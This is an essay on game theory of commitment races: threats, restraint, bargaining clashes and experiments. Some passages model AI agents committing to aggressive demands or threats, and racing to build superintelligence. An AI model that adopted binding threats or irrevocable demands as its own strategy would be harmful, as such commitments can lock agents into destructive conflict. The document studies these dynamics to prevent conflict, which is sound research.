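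DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, calls this kind of proposal the "Fair Policy". An agent that follows it demands a fair share and rejects unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni asks why the other party should choose its demands in response to this policy. The agent refuses to adapt to the other party's commitments to avoid being exploited. The other party could reason the same way and commit to a large demand without finding out whom it is dealing with, hoping that most others will give in. By the time the two meet, it is too late for the Fair Policy to deter that demand.

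The policy would still work if nearly all capable agents adopted it, but DiGiovanni doubts they would. Agents learn how to bargain from those they have dealt with, who will differ from one agent to the next. Some agents may also have to make important commitments before they are very capable. Still, he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because fair demands are safer: more agents will accept them. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he disagrees with those who think intelligence guarantees that they will.

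In a later exchange, Kokotajlo pointed out that others might harm an agent that never gives in to threats, but they can't exploit it, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. DiGiovanni agreed and added that whoever does the harm isn't necessarily stupid, because they may be carrying out a commitment that seemed worthwhile when they made it.

Yudkowsky's objection and DiGiovanni's reply are largely compatible. A policy of refusing to give in removes the gain from a threat if the threatener learns of the policy before committing, just as B could protect its coin by committing first. An agent that has always visibly refused has, in effect, already won the race against later threateners. But if the threatener commits without knowing of the policy, the threat is a mistake for the threatener and can still do harm. Kokotajlo observed that agents have a reason to hurry into commitments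 that protect them from exploitation, as well as into commitments to exploit others.

### Reputation and outside punishment

Kokotajlo accepts that concern for reputation usually outweighs the advantage of an early threat. Even an agent that cares only about consequences will not give its lunch money to a bully if it thinks doing so will invite much more bullying. Suppose the target loses 1 each time it gives in, and loses 20 if it refuses, but refusing ends the demands. It should give in if it expects only one demand, but refuse if it expects more than 20.

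Refusing threats to build a reputation works least well against the most severe threats, because a target that would not survive refusing can't benefit from the reputation. Reputation can also help the threatener, since carrying out one threat makes the next more believable.

The essay cites the folk theorem to support its claim that the party that commits first can prevail even when reputation matters. The theorem shows that when players meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, many different outcomes can be equilibria. When a reader asked how this supported the claim, Kokotajlo said he hadn't meant that the theorem proved anything. His point was that if both players start out expecting one of them to punish any departure from the arrangement it prefers, that player will get its way. But the theorem also allows the other player to get its way, so we can't conclude from it that the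 player that commits first will prevail.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why reputation might restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. Some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against, and their threats may be more devastating. They may also not believe that they live among other powerful agents who would exploit any weakness. These are conjectures about systems that did not exist when he wrote the essay in 2019.

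Others can also make threats unprofitable by punishing them. In a later discussion, Kokotajlo noted that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. Even if the family sees the threat, believes it and is willing to pay, kidnapping is unattractive to someone who expects to go to prison for it.

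### Contests between unequal sides

So far, both sides have been equally able to benefit from going first. When one side is stronger, it may prefer to wait, as the favourite does in lobbying contests. Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that a favourite that goes first puts in more effort than it would if both sides moved at the same time. Baik and Shogren, in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a 1992 comment on Dixit, considered what happens when the sides can choose when to move.

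Suppose that a prize is worth 90 to the stronger side and 60 to the weaker one. Each unit of effort costs 1, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The standard solution gives these results:

| | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Stronger side's payoff | Weaker side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose at once** | 21.6 | 14.4 | 32.4 | 9.6 |
| **Stronger side leads** | 33.75 | 11.25 | 33.75 | 3.75 |
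| **Weaker side leads** | 20 | 10 | 40 | 10 |

The weaker side does better by moving early, whatever the other side does. When it does, the stronger side gets 40 by waiting and 32.4 by also moving early, so it waits. Both sides then put in less effort, and the total falls from 36 to 30.

This matches the general result that Wolfgang Leininger proved in 1993, which *More on more efficient rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) restates. In his model, the weaker player always moves first, and the two sides together spend less than if they moved at the same time.

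The stronger side would gain by committing first (L is above S), but it would gain more if the other side did so (F is above L), so it has no reason to race. The weaker side does want to go first, but it would commit to restraint.

The result depends on the prize being fixed. In *Endogenous timing in general rent-seeking and conflict models* (2012), Hoffmann and Rota-Graziosi let the prize's value depend on what the two sides do, as it might in a war that damages the disputed territory. They found that both sides may then choose to move at the same time, and that there may be more than one equilibrium.

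Whether an early threat pays also depends on what the sides can commit to. As Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann note, going first in this kind of model means committing unconditionally to a fixed level of effort. Suppose the stronger side could instead bind itself to spend 60 if the weaker side makes any effort, and next to nothing if it makes none. The weaker side would lose money by competing, so it would stay out, and the stronger side would get almost the full 90. It gets only 40 by waiting, so if it can make such a binding threat, the stronger side wants to go first too.

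## Why early restraint seldom pays, and the exceptions

The argument's fourth premise is that restraint, unlike a threat, gives no special reward to the party that commits to it first. How far that holds depends on whether the party asks for nothing in return, the same restraint from the other side, or terms of its own choosing.

### Restraint with nothing in return

If a side loses something by restraining itself and the other side can exploit that restraint, each side does better to wait. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party that binds itself to cooperate gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5, so committing sooner would only make it lose sooner.

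Some contests over restraint have different payoffs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would risk war, loss of control over the AI and an extreme concentration of power at home. They conclude that each state would rather hold back as long as the other did too, which they call a trust dilemma. Their payoffs amount to 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

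This is a version of the Stag Hunt. If one state could bind itself to hold back and prove that it had, the other would be choosing between 10 and 2, so it would hold back as well. Both would get 10, whichever state made the commitment. Even without a commitment, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do so.

But if the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again, and the first state to bind itself would end up with 0. Distrust can also defeat restraint even when the dangers of racing are obvious. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. They doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh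 a state's fear for its survival, so they put more hope in inspections, which don't change the payoffs but let each state see that the other is holding back.

People sometimes go first anyway. *Voluntary Leadership* (2013) reports an experiment in which participants could choose when to contribute to a common good. Many led with generous contributions. Some did so strategically, expecting others to be at least as generous, while some were willing to lead at a personal cost. If the strategic leaders' expectations are correct, giving first without conditions works much like a conditional offer.

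### The same restraint from both sides

A party that commits to hold back only if the other side does too avoids being exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this commitment benefits both sides equally, whichever side makes it.

Kurzban et al. (2001) describe an earlier experiment that suggests how much this protection matters. Players could make binding pledges for a later phase of the game. When a pledge bound only the player who made it, contributions were about 36% of the players' endowments. When it also bound everyone else in the group to the same amount, they were as high as 73%. A pledge that binds others is stronger than a conditional offer, because the others can't refuse, but both protect the player who makes them from giving more than everyone else.

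### Restraint on chosen terms

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10, and two sides would split this evenly if neither could commit. If one side commits to hold back only if it gets 9, the other can have 1 or nothing, and will take the 1 if it cares only about its own payoff. So L is 9, S is 5 and F is 1, and both sides have reason to commit first, like the buyer and seller in Schelling's "cross my heart" society. Restraint on such harsh terms can be hard to tell from a threat, since "I will hold back only if I get 9" and "I will race unless I get 9" commit a side to the same behaviour.

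The two sides can divide the gains unequally without exchanging money if one restrains itself less than the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could commit to cooperate 40% of the time if B always cooperates, and never otherwise. B would then expect 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate, and A would expect 4.2. That is more than the 3 A would get if both always cooperated, even though the total falls from 6 to 5.4. A state could similarly offer to scrap 40 missiles if its rival scraps 100.

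If the other side refuses such a large demand, perhaps because it finds the terms insulting, both sides lose the benefits of restraint. Committing to demand 9 is better than settling for 5 only if the other side is more than about 56% likely to accept.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that the terms of restraint between states are nearly always open to dispute. He thought that most efforts to cooperate involve both a coordination problem and a Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas political scientists had tended to ask which of the two a problem such as arms control was. States that would all prefer some arms treaty to none will disagree about which of the many possible treaties is best, and they have to settle on one before they can worry about cheating.

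In Fearon's model, states first bargain over a deal and then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each keeps to the deal because the other would retaliate if it cheated. The threat of retaliation works only if the states care enough about the future. But the longer a deal will last, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms.

For example, suppose a treaty would be worth 10 a year until a fixed date. One side can accept 5 a year now, or hold out for a year with nothing and then get 6 a year. With four years left, it would get 20 by accepting and 18 by holding out, but with twenty years left, it would get 100 by accepting and 114 by holding out. Fearon suggested that this kind of bargaining may explain the arms competition of the early Cold War better than the older theory of cooperation does.

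In Fearon's model, the two sides delay rather than rush while terms are still open, because each waits for the other to give in. A side that could bind itself irrevocably to its terms would not have to wait, and would want to announce them before the other side announced its own.

### Leaving the burden to the other side

Another exception arises when only one side has to hold back. For example, two states might share a lake where the fish will die unless one of the states closes its chemical plant. Closing a plant costs its owner 4, and a healthy lake is worth 6 to each state. If state A first makes it impossible to close its own plant, perhaps by signing a contract it can't break, B must choose between closing its plant for a net gain of 2 and losing the fish. B closes its plant, and A gets 6.

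So L is 6 and F is 2. Suppose neither state can commit and both choose at the same time. In the equilibrium that treats them alike, each closes its plant with probability 1/3, each has an expected payoff of 2, and the fish die about 44% of the time. Compared with that, A's commitment saves the fish and leaves B no worse off. But if the states would otherwise have shared the cost and got 4 each, A gains 2 by committing and B loses 2.

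Strictly speaking, A has committed not to restrain itself. The example shows that two sides can race over restraint even when neither threatens the other, because each hurries to make sure the other is the one who holds back.

Economists have studied the same problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, Varian (1990) considered two parties who contribute in turn. In his simplest model, the second party tops up the total to the amount it would have provided alone. If the first party gives less than that, its gift only replaces money the second would have given anyway. The first party therefore gives either nothing or as much as it would alone.

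To put numbers on this, suppose each party starts with 2 units of money. The keener party's benefit from the public good is the natural logarithm of the total contributions, and the other party's benefit is 0.8 times that. Alone, the keener party would contribute 1 and the other would contribute 0.8. Their payoffs, counting the money they keep, are:

| | Goes first | Both choose at once | Goes second |
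|---|---|---|---|
| **Keener party** | 1.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Less keen party** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.02 |

When both choose at once, the keener party makes the whole contribution. If it goes first, it can contribute nothing and leave the other party to provide 0.8. The less keen party already contributes nothing when both choose at once, so it gains nothing by going first, but it loses almost half its payoff if it goes second. Like DARPA in the funding example, it moves early only to avoid going second.

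Varian also proved that if the parties could bid for the right to go first, the less keen party would bid more. With these numbers, it would pay up to 0.98 and the keener party up to 0.78. The less keen party gains more from going first because the keener party, left to provide the good, would contribute more. If the less keen party's benefit were under about 37% of the keener party's, going first would give no advantage, because the keener party would contribute in full even if it went first. Varian found that contributing in sequence never produces more of the public good than contributing at the same time, and can produce less.

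Even an offer to help can shift the burden. Suppose two parties both have the keener party's preferences and contribute 0.5 each. If one binds itself to pay 1% of whatever the other contributes, the other will want slightly more of the public good and will end up providing all of it. The helper then pays about 0.01 instead of 0.5. But if both parties simultaneously choose what share of the other's costs to pay, the only equilibrium is for each to pay half. Total contributions then rise from 1 to 2, which is the efficient amount.

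Varian assumed that contributions are substitutes, meaning that one party's contribution makes the other's less necessary. Kempf and Rota-Graziosi (2009), in *Leadership in Public Good Provision*, also considered complements, where one party's contribution makes the other's more useful. They studied two governments whose public spending affects each other's citizens and which can choose when to act. With substitutes, such as reducing pollution, each government would rather lead, because the leader can do less and count on the follower to do more. Both therefore move early, and neither ends up leading. At least one government would rather follow when contributions are complements, as with allies' defence spending, and both do better if one leads than if they choose at the same time.

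Anti-drug cooperation between the United States and Colombia is a mixed case. Kempf and Rota-Graziosi suggest that Colombian intelligence work makes American efforts more effective, while additional American helicopters reduce the value of further Colombian efforts. According to their theorem, Colombia leads and commits to doing more than it otherwise would, because the United States will respond by doing more too. Colombia is then better off than if it had followed. They match examples to cases only loosely, but the result shows that an early commitment to help can benefit the party that makes it, even without harsh terms or shifting the burden to the other party.

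Real people punish some of this behaviour. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's model with 192 participants at the University of Nottingham. In each pair, one player benefited more from the public good than the other. Each player had 17 tokens to keep or contribute, and changed partners between rounds.

When the player who benefited more went first, the model predicted that this player would contribute nothing and the other would contribute 6 tokens, earning them 1,340 and 890 points respectively. The pairs contributed 10.2 tokens on average, compared with 14.3 when both players chose at once. Going in sequence reduced contributions, as Varian had predicted, but the first movers did not get the advantage they had in the model.

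Gächter and colleagues attribute this to punishment. When the player who benefited less went first, the second player contributed less than was in its own interest in 49% of games. Across the treatments where the model predicted an advantage to going first, about two thirds of such punishments followed a first contribution of two tokens or fewer.

The second movers were less inclined to reward generosity. In another version, the players' benefits differed so much that the player who benefited more was predicted to contribute 15 tokens even when going first, and the other nothing. The results were close to this prediction. Participants thus made it less profitable to shift the burden early, but did little to make taking it up early profitable.

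### Whether every commitment rewards the first

In the exchange with DiGiovanni, Kokotajlo said that the incentive to be first applies to every kind of commitment, including those that neither exploit others nor protect against exploitation. An agent wants others' decisions to depend on its own, rather than the reverse.

The examples in this section support the remark only in part:

| Commitment | Payoff of the party that commits first (L) | Payoff of the other party (F) |
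|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional restraint, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 0 | 5 |
| **Unconditional restraint, trust dilemma** | 10 | 10 |
| **Restraint if the other does the same, Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 3 |
| **Restraint only in return for 9 out of 10** | 9 | 1 |
| **Refusal to close one's own plant** | 6 | 2 |

A party loses nothing by offering to hold back if the other does. With unconditional restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, each party would much prefer the other to decide first.

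Kokotajlo's remark is more plausible if it is about the freedom to choose any commitment rather than about each commitment separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a party with that freedom would make the 40% offer and get 4.2 rather than offer full cooperation for full cooperation. Its rival would want to do the same, so both would hurry to commit, even though many of the commitments available to them give no reason to hurry. But the freedom has to be wide. A price leader can choose any price and still earns less than its follower, because it can't make its price depend on what the follower does.

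### Being early and being first

Parties can also have a reason to commit early without having a reason to commit before each other. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example set before a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI would rapidly improve itself. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.) The United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1.

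Forethought assumes that each state's utility is the logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In base 10, the utility of 10,000 units is 4 and the utility of 1 unit is 0. An even chance of ending up with either amount therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as having 100 units for certain. If the states agree now to share the resources equally, each gets 5,000 units.

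The agreement is possible because neither state knows who will win. Suppose they wait until one of them has a 99% chance of winning. The favourite will then insist on at least 9,120 units, and the other will accept anything over about 1.1. That still leaves about 879 units to bargain over, but if they split those evenly, the favourite gets about 9,560 and the other about 440. A state that doesn't yet know which it will be would value that prospect at about 2,050 units, less than half of what it would get by agreeing now.

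Both states therefore benefit from signing soon, but if an equal split is the only deal available, signing before the other brings no advantage. This is not a commitment race, because the two states would jointly choose to commit as soon as possible.

However, the states could also agree to an unequal split. At even odds, each would accept anything over 100 units, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 1% to the gamble. The first state to commit to demanding 9,800 units would leave its rival 200, still twice what the gamble is worth to the rival. Going first therefore again brings a large reward once the states can choose the terms.

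That reward is largest at the beginning, when uncertainty about who will win makes a deal valuable to both states but also gives them the most to fight over. The amount they have to bargain over falls from 9,800 units at even odds to about 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 879 at 99%.

A state that is ahead may have reason to hold out, but Forethought doesn't expect this to prevent early deals, because the other state can offer it a larger share to settle now and both can still be better off. Forethought is more worried about enforcement, because a state that became sure of winning would want to break the agreement. It is also more worried that people will make momentous decisions before they are wise enough. This last worry doesn't depend on rivalry, since two states that hurry into a fair agreement can still regret its terms.

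### Threats, restraint and who gets what

These cases suggest dividing commitments by whom they favour, rather than into threats and restraint as the premise does. Throwing out a steering wheel, demanding 9 out of 10 and refusing to close a plant are worth committing to first because each settles who gets what in favour of the party that commits, and the other party can only choose its best response. Restraint in exchange for the same restraint doesn't change who gets what. Unconditional restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes it in the other side's favour, so each side waits.

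Some threats don't change the division either. Suppose two states at peace each want only to deter the other from attacking. The first binds itself to retaliate if attacked, and later the second does the same. Both keep what they had, so committing first gained the first state nothing at the second's expense. The second state must commit before the first has a chance to attack it, but that gives it no reason to commit before the first state does.

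The contrast between threats and restraint is still a useful rough guide. People usually make threats to get something, but when they offer restraint, there is often an obvious deal in which both sides show the same restraint. Someone who demands better terms can expect resentment, and perhaps refusal.

But the guide is least reliable where the sides differ, because it may be unclear what counts as "the same" restraint. If one state has more missiles and the other has better ones, they could agree to equal numbers, equal percentage cuts or equal remaining strength, and they will prefer different rules. States that can revise their demands may argue about this for years, as Fearon's model suggests. If they could instead hand their demands to software that nobody could overrule, each would have a reason to commit to its preferred rule first, and they could race to set the terms of restraint.

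## What happens when both sides have already committed

The argument's third premise is that rivals clash because they hurry to commit. In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, the two sides clash because both sign before either letter arrives. But each could have foreseen this, so it isn't obvious why both would take the risk. Economists have found that each side may gamble on being the only one whose commitment holds, even when neither can gain by being quicker.

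### Commitments that may not hold

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's account of bargaining in a model where neither side knows how binding its own demand will be. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a slightly simpler version.

Two sides have to divide a surplus worth 1, and they announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than 1, each side gets what it asked for and they split anything left over. Otherwise, each side finds out how much it would lose by backing down, but not how much the other would lose. With probability q, the loss is greater than the whole surplus, so the side is committed to its demand. With probability 1 − q, it loses nothing by backing down. The sides then decide, again at the same time, whether to stick to their demands or accept what the other's demand leaves them. If both stick, both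 get nothing.

This uncertainty is realistic because the cost of backing down often depends on other people. In Dutta's example, the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government took incompatible public positions on an anti-corruption bill before either knew whom the public would support. Hazare attracted so many supporters that giving way would have badly damaged his credibility. The government had less to lose, and it eventually backed down.

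Suppose q is 40% and both sides plan to demand half. If A demands 0.75 instead, there is a 16% chance that both will be stuck and get nothing, and a 24% chance that only A will be stuck, in which case B gives in. Across all cases, A expects 0.525, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by demanding half.

B faces the same temptation. In one equilibrium, each side demands 0.7 and backs down if it can do so without penalty. Each then expects 0.42 instead of 0.5, because both sides get nothing 16% of the time. Giving in at the start is no better, since the other side's demand leaves only 0.3.

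If q is below 50%, every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict. If q is above 50%, an even split can also be an equilibrium, because a side that raised its demand would be too likely to end up with both sides stuck to their demands. But the two sides may not reach that equilibrium. When q is 90%, in another equilibrium, each side demands 0.95 and both get nothing 81% of the time.

### Commitments that always hold

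Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, considered what happens if committing has a small cost. They used iterated strict dominance, which removes any choice that does worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, then repeats the process with the remaining choices.

Suppose that commitments never fail and that committing lowers a side's payoff by 0.01. Two uncommitted sides split the surplus evenly, and an uncommitted side accepts whatever a committed one leaves it.

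Neither side will then commit to demanding half or less. A side that stays uncommitted gets half if the other is uncommitted too, and otherwise gets whatever the other's demand leaves. Either way, it doesn't lose the 0.01 for committing.

But if every commitment is to more than half, any two commitments clash. A commitment can succeed only against an uncommitted side, and that side will accept anything, so there is no reason to demand less than everything. Each side therefore has two choices left:

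| | B stays uncommitted | B demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays uncommitted** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.99 |
| **A demands everything** | 0.99, 0 | −0.01, −0.01 |

This is an extreme form of Chicken. In two of its equilibria, one side commits and gets everything. In the third, each side commits with probability 98%, so they clash about 96% of the time and each has an expected payoff of only 0.01. Clashes are common because the side that gives in gets nothing, which is hardly better than fighting.

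An even split is not among the three outcomes, although it would suit both sides far better than the third. In a related working paper, *Disagreement and Authority* (2007), Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only workable alternative to costly conflict was for one side to have authority over the other.

### Commitments that usually hold

Ellingsen and Miettinen found that when each attempt to commit succeeds with a probability q below 1, the only outcome that survives is one where both sides try to commit. They then clash with probability q², even though one might expect clashes to become rarer if commitments sometimes failed.

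Suppose both sides try to claim the whole surplus, and split it evenly if both attempts fail. A gets everything if only its own attempt succeeds, which has probability q(1 − q). It gets half if both fail, which has probability (1 − q)². Ignoring the small cost of committing, A therefore expects q(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2, or (1 − q²)/2. If q is 0.9, A expects 0.095 of the surplus, compared with 0.5 if neither side could commit.

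A would do even worse by holding back alone. It would then get half if B's attempt failed and nothing if it succeeded, for an expected payoff of (1 − q)/2, or 0.05. The full set of payoffs is:

| | B holds back | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| **A tries to commit** | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.095, 0.095 |

The chance of failure has turned Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. When commitments always held, a side that was sure the other would commit got a payoff 0.01 higher by not committing. Now B's attempt has a 10% chance of failing, and if it fails, A does much better if it has also made an attempt. A should therefore try to commit whatever B does, as long as the payoff deducted for trying is less than 0.045.

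More reliable commitments make both sides worse off. Increasing q from 10% to 50% raises the chance of a clash from 1% to 25% and lowers each side's expected payoff from 0.495 to 0.375.

Neither side in this model gains by being fast, because both move at once. They clash because neither can see whether the other's attempt to commit has succeeded. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) likewise traces incompatible positions to parties that act simultaneously, or without knowing each other's moves, when their commitments may fail.

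Suppose instead that A goes first and B sees the result before deciding what to do. If A succeeds, B gives up and gets nothing. If A fails, B makes its own attempt and expects 0.95. They never clash, and with q at 0.9, A expects 0.905 and B expects 0.095.

L is 0.905, while F and S are both 0.095. If A leads, B does no worse by following than it would if both moved at once, and A gains everything the two would have lost by clashing. Each side would still rather lead, so both have a reason to race. But if one side clearly wins the race, the result is unfair rather than destructive.

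For this to work, B has to see whether A's commitment holds. If B knows only that A has tried to commit, B still does better by making its own attempt. A government may be in this position if it hears a rival's public pledge but can't tell how binding the pledge is.

### When a larger demand is harder to defend

In the model with a fixed q, a demand for everything is as likely to hold as a demand for slightly more than half. But someone who demands everything leaves the other side no reason to give in.

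Dutta allows for this by letting the cost of backing down take any value, including moderate ones, and letting both sides learn it almost exactly once they have made their demands. Suppose A demands 0.8, B demands 0.6, and backing down would cost either of them 0.3. A would still gain 0.1 by accepting B's offer of 0.4, but B would lose 0.1 by accepting A's offer of 0.2, so B sticks to its demand and A gives in.

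When both sides face the same cost, either the one that has demanded clearly more gives in or the two deadlock. Each therefore wants to demand a little less than the other, and Dutta proves that they never conflict if neither chooses its demand at random. If their costs are independent, conflict also disappears if high costs are common enough.

*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models what happens when two sides make incompatible demands. Either side can concede, but the penalty for doing so rises with the size of the concession. If neither concedes, they make new demands in the next round, when an agreement is worth less to them.

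For example, suppose a side that concedes 0.04 also loses another 0.04 as a penalty, and that waiting a round reduces the value of a deal by 10%. A and B are about to agree on 0.95 for A and 0.05 for B. If B raises its demand to 0.09, A can concede and keep 0.87 after the penalty, or wait for the original deal, which is worth 0.855 to it now, so A will concede. B would get 0.01 by conceding and can expect 0.045 by waiting, so it will stick to its demand. B is in the stronger position because A's much larger share gives A much more to lose from delay.

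With these numbers, if the sides always avoid needless delay, each gets between a third and two thirds of the surplus. If the penalty for conceding were nine times as high, each would get between 47% and 53%. The side that is more patient or faces a higher penalty for conceding tends to get more.

Less familiar bargainers may still hold out for several rounds, starting with extreme demands and gradually moderating them. Canada's position, for example, softened between rounds of its talks with the United States over Arctic waters in the 1980s. Its public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise, but in a later round they sidestepped the issue.

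Because commitments in this model last only one round, a clash wastes time but does no other harm. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, also found that sides who take turns making offers agree immediately if their commitments expire after each round. Miettinen and Perea expect some of the surplus to be wasted if commitments carry over into later rounds. These results therefore offer little reassurance if a commitment lasts indefinitely or the first clash is a war.

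Adding parties can also make agreement harder. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) studies parties that can each try to bind themselves to reject any deal that gives them less than a chosen share. A commitment sometimes fails because of what the paper calls a loophole. For instance, a country might insist that cuts in emissions be proportional to emissions per person, and then new evidence might show that its own are higher than it thought.

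If every party has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. An equilibrium without delay exists only if commitments are reliable enough and the parties are few enough. The delay disappears if the rules allow a deal that leaves out even one party, because the parties then compete to be included. But such rules are little help when the deal is meant to restrain every state that could start a war.

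### Two AIs that each demand 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs, gave an example of a clash in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are bargaining over a resource, and each can create a successor that will always demand 60% of it. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may create such a successor before either learns that the other has. Neither successor can accept the 40% that the other would leave it.

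One remedy is for each AI to demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center points out that an AI might worry that its rival would see this escape clause and exploit it by making a high demand. The first AI might then leave the clause out.

The danger of this temptation depends on the size of the demand. Suppose the AIs get nothing if they clash and split the resource evenly if both include the escape clause. If only one includes it, that AI gets 40% and the other gets 60%. This is another version of Chicken. In the symmetric equilibrium, each AI leaves out the clause with probability 20%, so they clash 4% of the time.

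If the demand is 90% instead, an AI that includes the clause may be left with only 10%. Each AI then leaves the clause out with probability 80%, so they clash 64% of the time. An AI that expects to get very little by giving in has less reason to protect itself against a clash.

### Different standards of fairness

Two agents can also clash when neither is trying to take advantage of the other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AIs that resolve to punish bullying but disagree about how much one side can fairly demand. One AI considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

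These rules often recommend the same division, but not always. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of land, and A can use all of it but B can use only 50 units. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 units and B about 33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could use.

Suppose A has adopted the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B the Nash solution. A asks for 67 units and B asks for 50. Each asks only for what it considers fair, but that demand is bullying by the other's standard. If both have committed to punishing bullying, they will fight over the extra 17 units.

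If each side held the other's standard, A would ask for 50 units and B for 33, and their demands would not conflict. Disagreement about fairness therefore causes a clash only when each side's standard favours itself. That may be common, though, if agents choose their standards with their own interests in mind.

Faster verification might prevent the clash over 60%, but it would not help here, because these AIs commit long before they meet. Each might still have chosen its standard in a hurry, to influence other agents it expected to meet. But an agent that took its time could make the same mistake if it never considered that others might reasonably use a different standard.

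### The wait to commit and the delay in being seen

If two sides can eventually see each other's commitments, the chance of a clash depends on how soon each commits and how long the other takes to notice. A simple illustrative model shows how these two factors interact.

Suppose each side waits an average of w before committing, and is equally likely to commit in any hour until it does. The other side sees the commitment after a delay of d. If a side sees its rival's commitment before making its own, it doesn't commit.

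Once one side has committed, the other still has an average wait of w. They clash if the other commits before the delay is over, which has probability 1 − exp(−d/w). Some examples are:

| Average wait before committing (w) | Delay before the other side sees it (d) | Chance of a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 day | 3% |
| 1 day | 1 day | 63% |
| 1 hour | 1 day | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 1 minute | 2% |

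The chance of a clash depends only on the ratio of the time each side takes to notice the other's commitment to the time it waits before committing. Machines that commit within an hour are very dangerous if their rivals take a day to notice. But if the rivals notice within a minute, a clash is less likely than between governments that take a month to commit and a day to notice.

The model supports the premise that haste causes clashes only if the delay before a rival learns of a commitment doesn't also shrink. A race gives each side a reason to commit sooner. If the average wait before committing falls from 30 days to 15 and the delay is still a day, the chance of a clash roughly doubles, to about 6%. But a side that has committed to a threat also has a reason to tell its rival quickly, which would shorten the delay.

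A message announcing a commitment can arrive within seconds, but a rival may need days to verify the commitment. If the rival won't give way until it has finished checking, d is the time the check takes, not the time the message takes.

A clash is unlikely only if each side can quickly verify the other's commitments. Suppose each side waits an hour on average before committing, and B can verify A's commitments within a minute, but A needs a day to verify B's. If A commits first, B will probably verify the commitment in time to avoid a clash. If B commits first, A will almost certainly commit before it finishes checking. Since either side is equally likely to go first, the overall chance of a clash is about 51%.

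The model also assumes that the two sides choose their times independently, which may be too optimistic. Two governments that wouldn't normally commit more than once in several years might both do so within an hour of the same border incident. Their long average wait would then give little protection, because each would be deciding just when the other was most likely to be deciding too.

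## Experiments on early commitment with people and AI models

The theory so far mostly assumes that each side wants the largest payoff it can get and expects the same of the other. Researchers have tested its predictions by paying people to play the games, and more recently by having AI systems play against each other.

### Dividing 12 euros

Chlaß and Miettinen had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over 12 euros. In each pair, a proposer offered a division and a responder set the smallest share he or she would accept. If the offer was lower than that, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing, so an agreement made the pair 10 euros better off.

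A third of the students played the usual ultimatum game, in which the proposer doesn't know the responder's minimum. Another third played a version where the responder could first commit to refusing anything below a chosen amount, and the proposer saw the commitment before making an offer. The rest played a version where both players could commit at the same time, and both saw the commitments before the proposer made an offer. Commitments were free and binding. The students played 16 rounds, with a new partner each time.

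If the players care only about money, a proposer in the usual game will claim all 12 euros. A responder who can commit will demand 10, leaving the proposer the 2 euros that he would get anyway. The responder should do just as well when both can commit. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because he can wait to see what the responder demands and keep the rest.

No responder committed to 10 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen estimate that the average commitment was about 6.4 euros, and the most common choice was an even split. When only responders could commit, about 80% of them asked for 5 or 6 euros in late rounds. Proposers in the usual game had a similar advantage but used it more greedily, and about 80% of experienced proposers claimed more than half.

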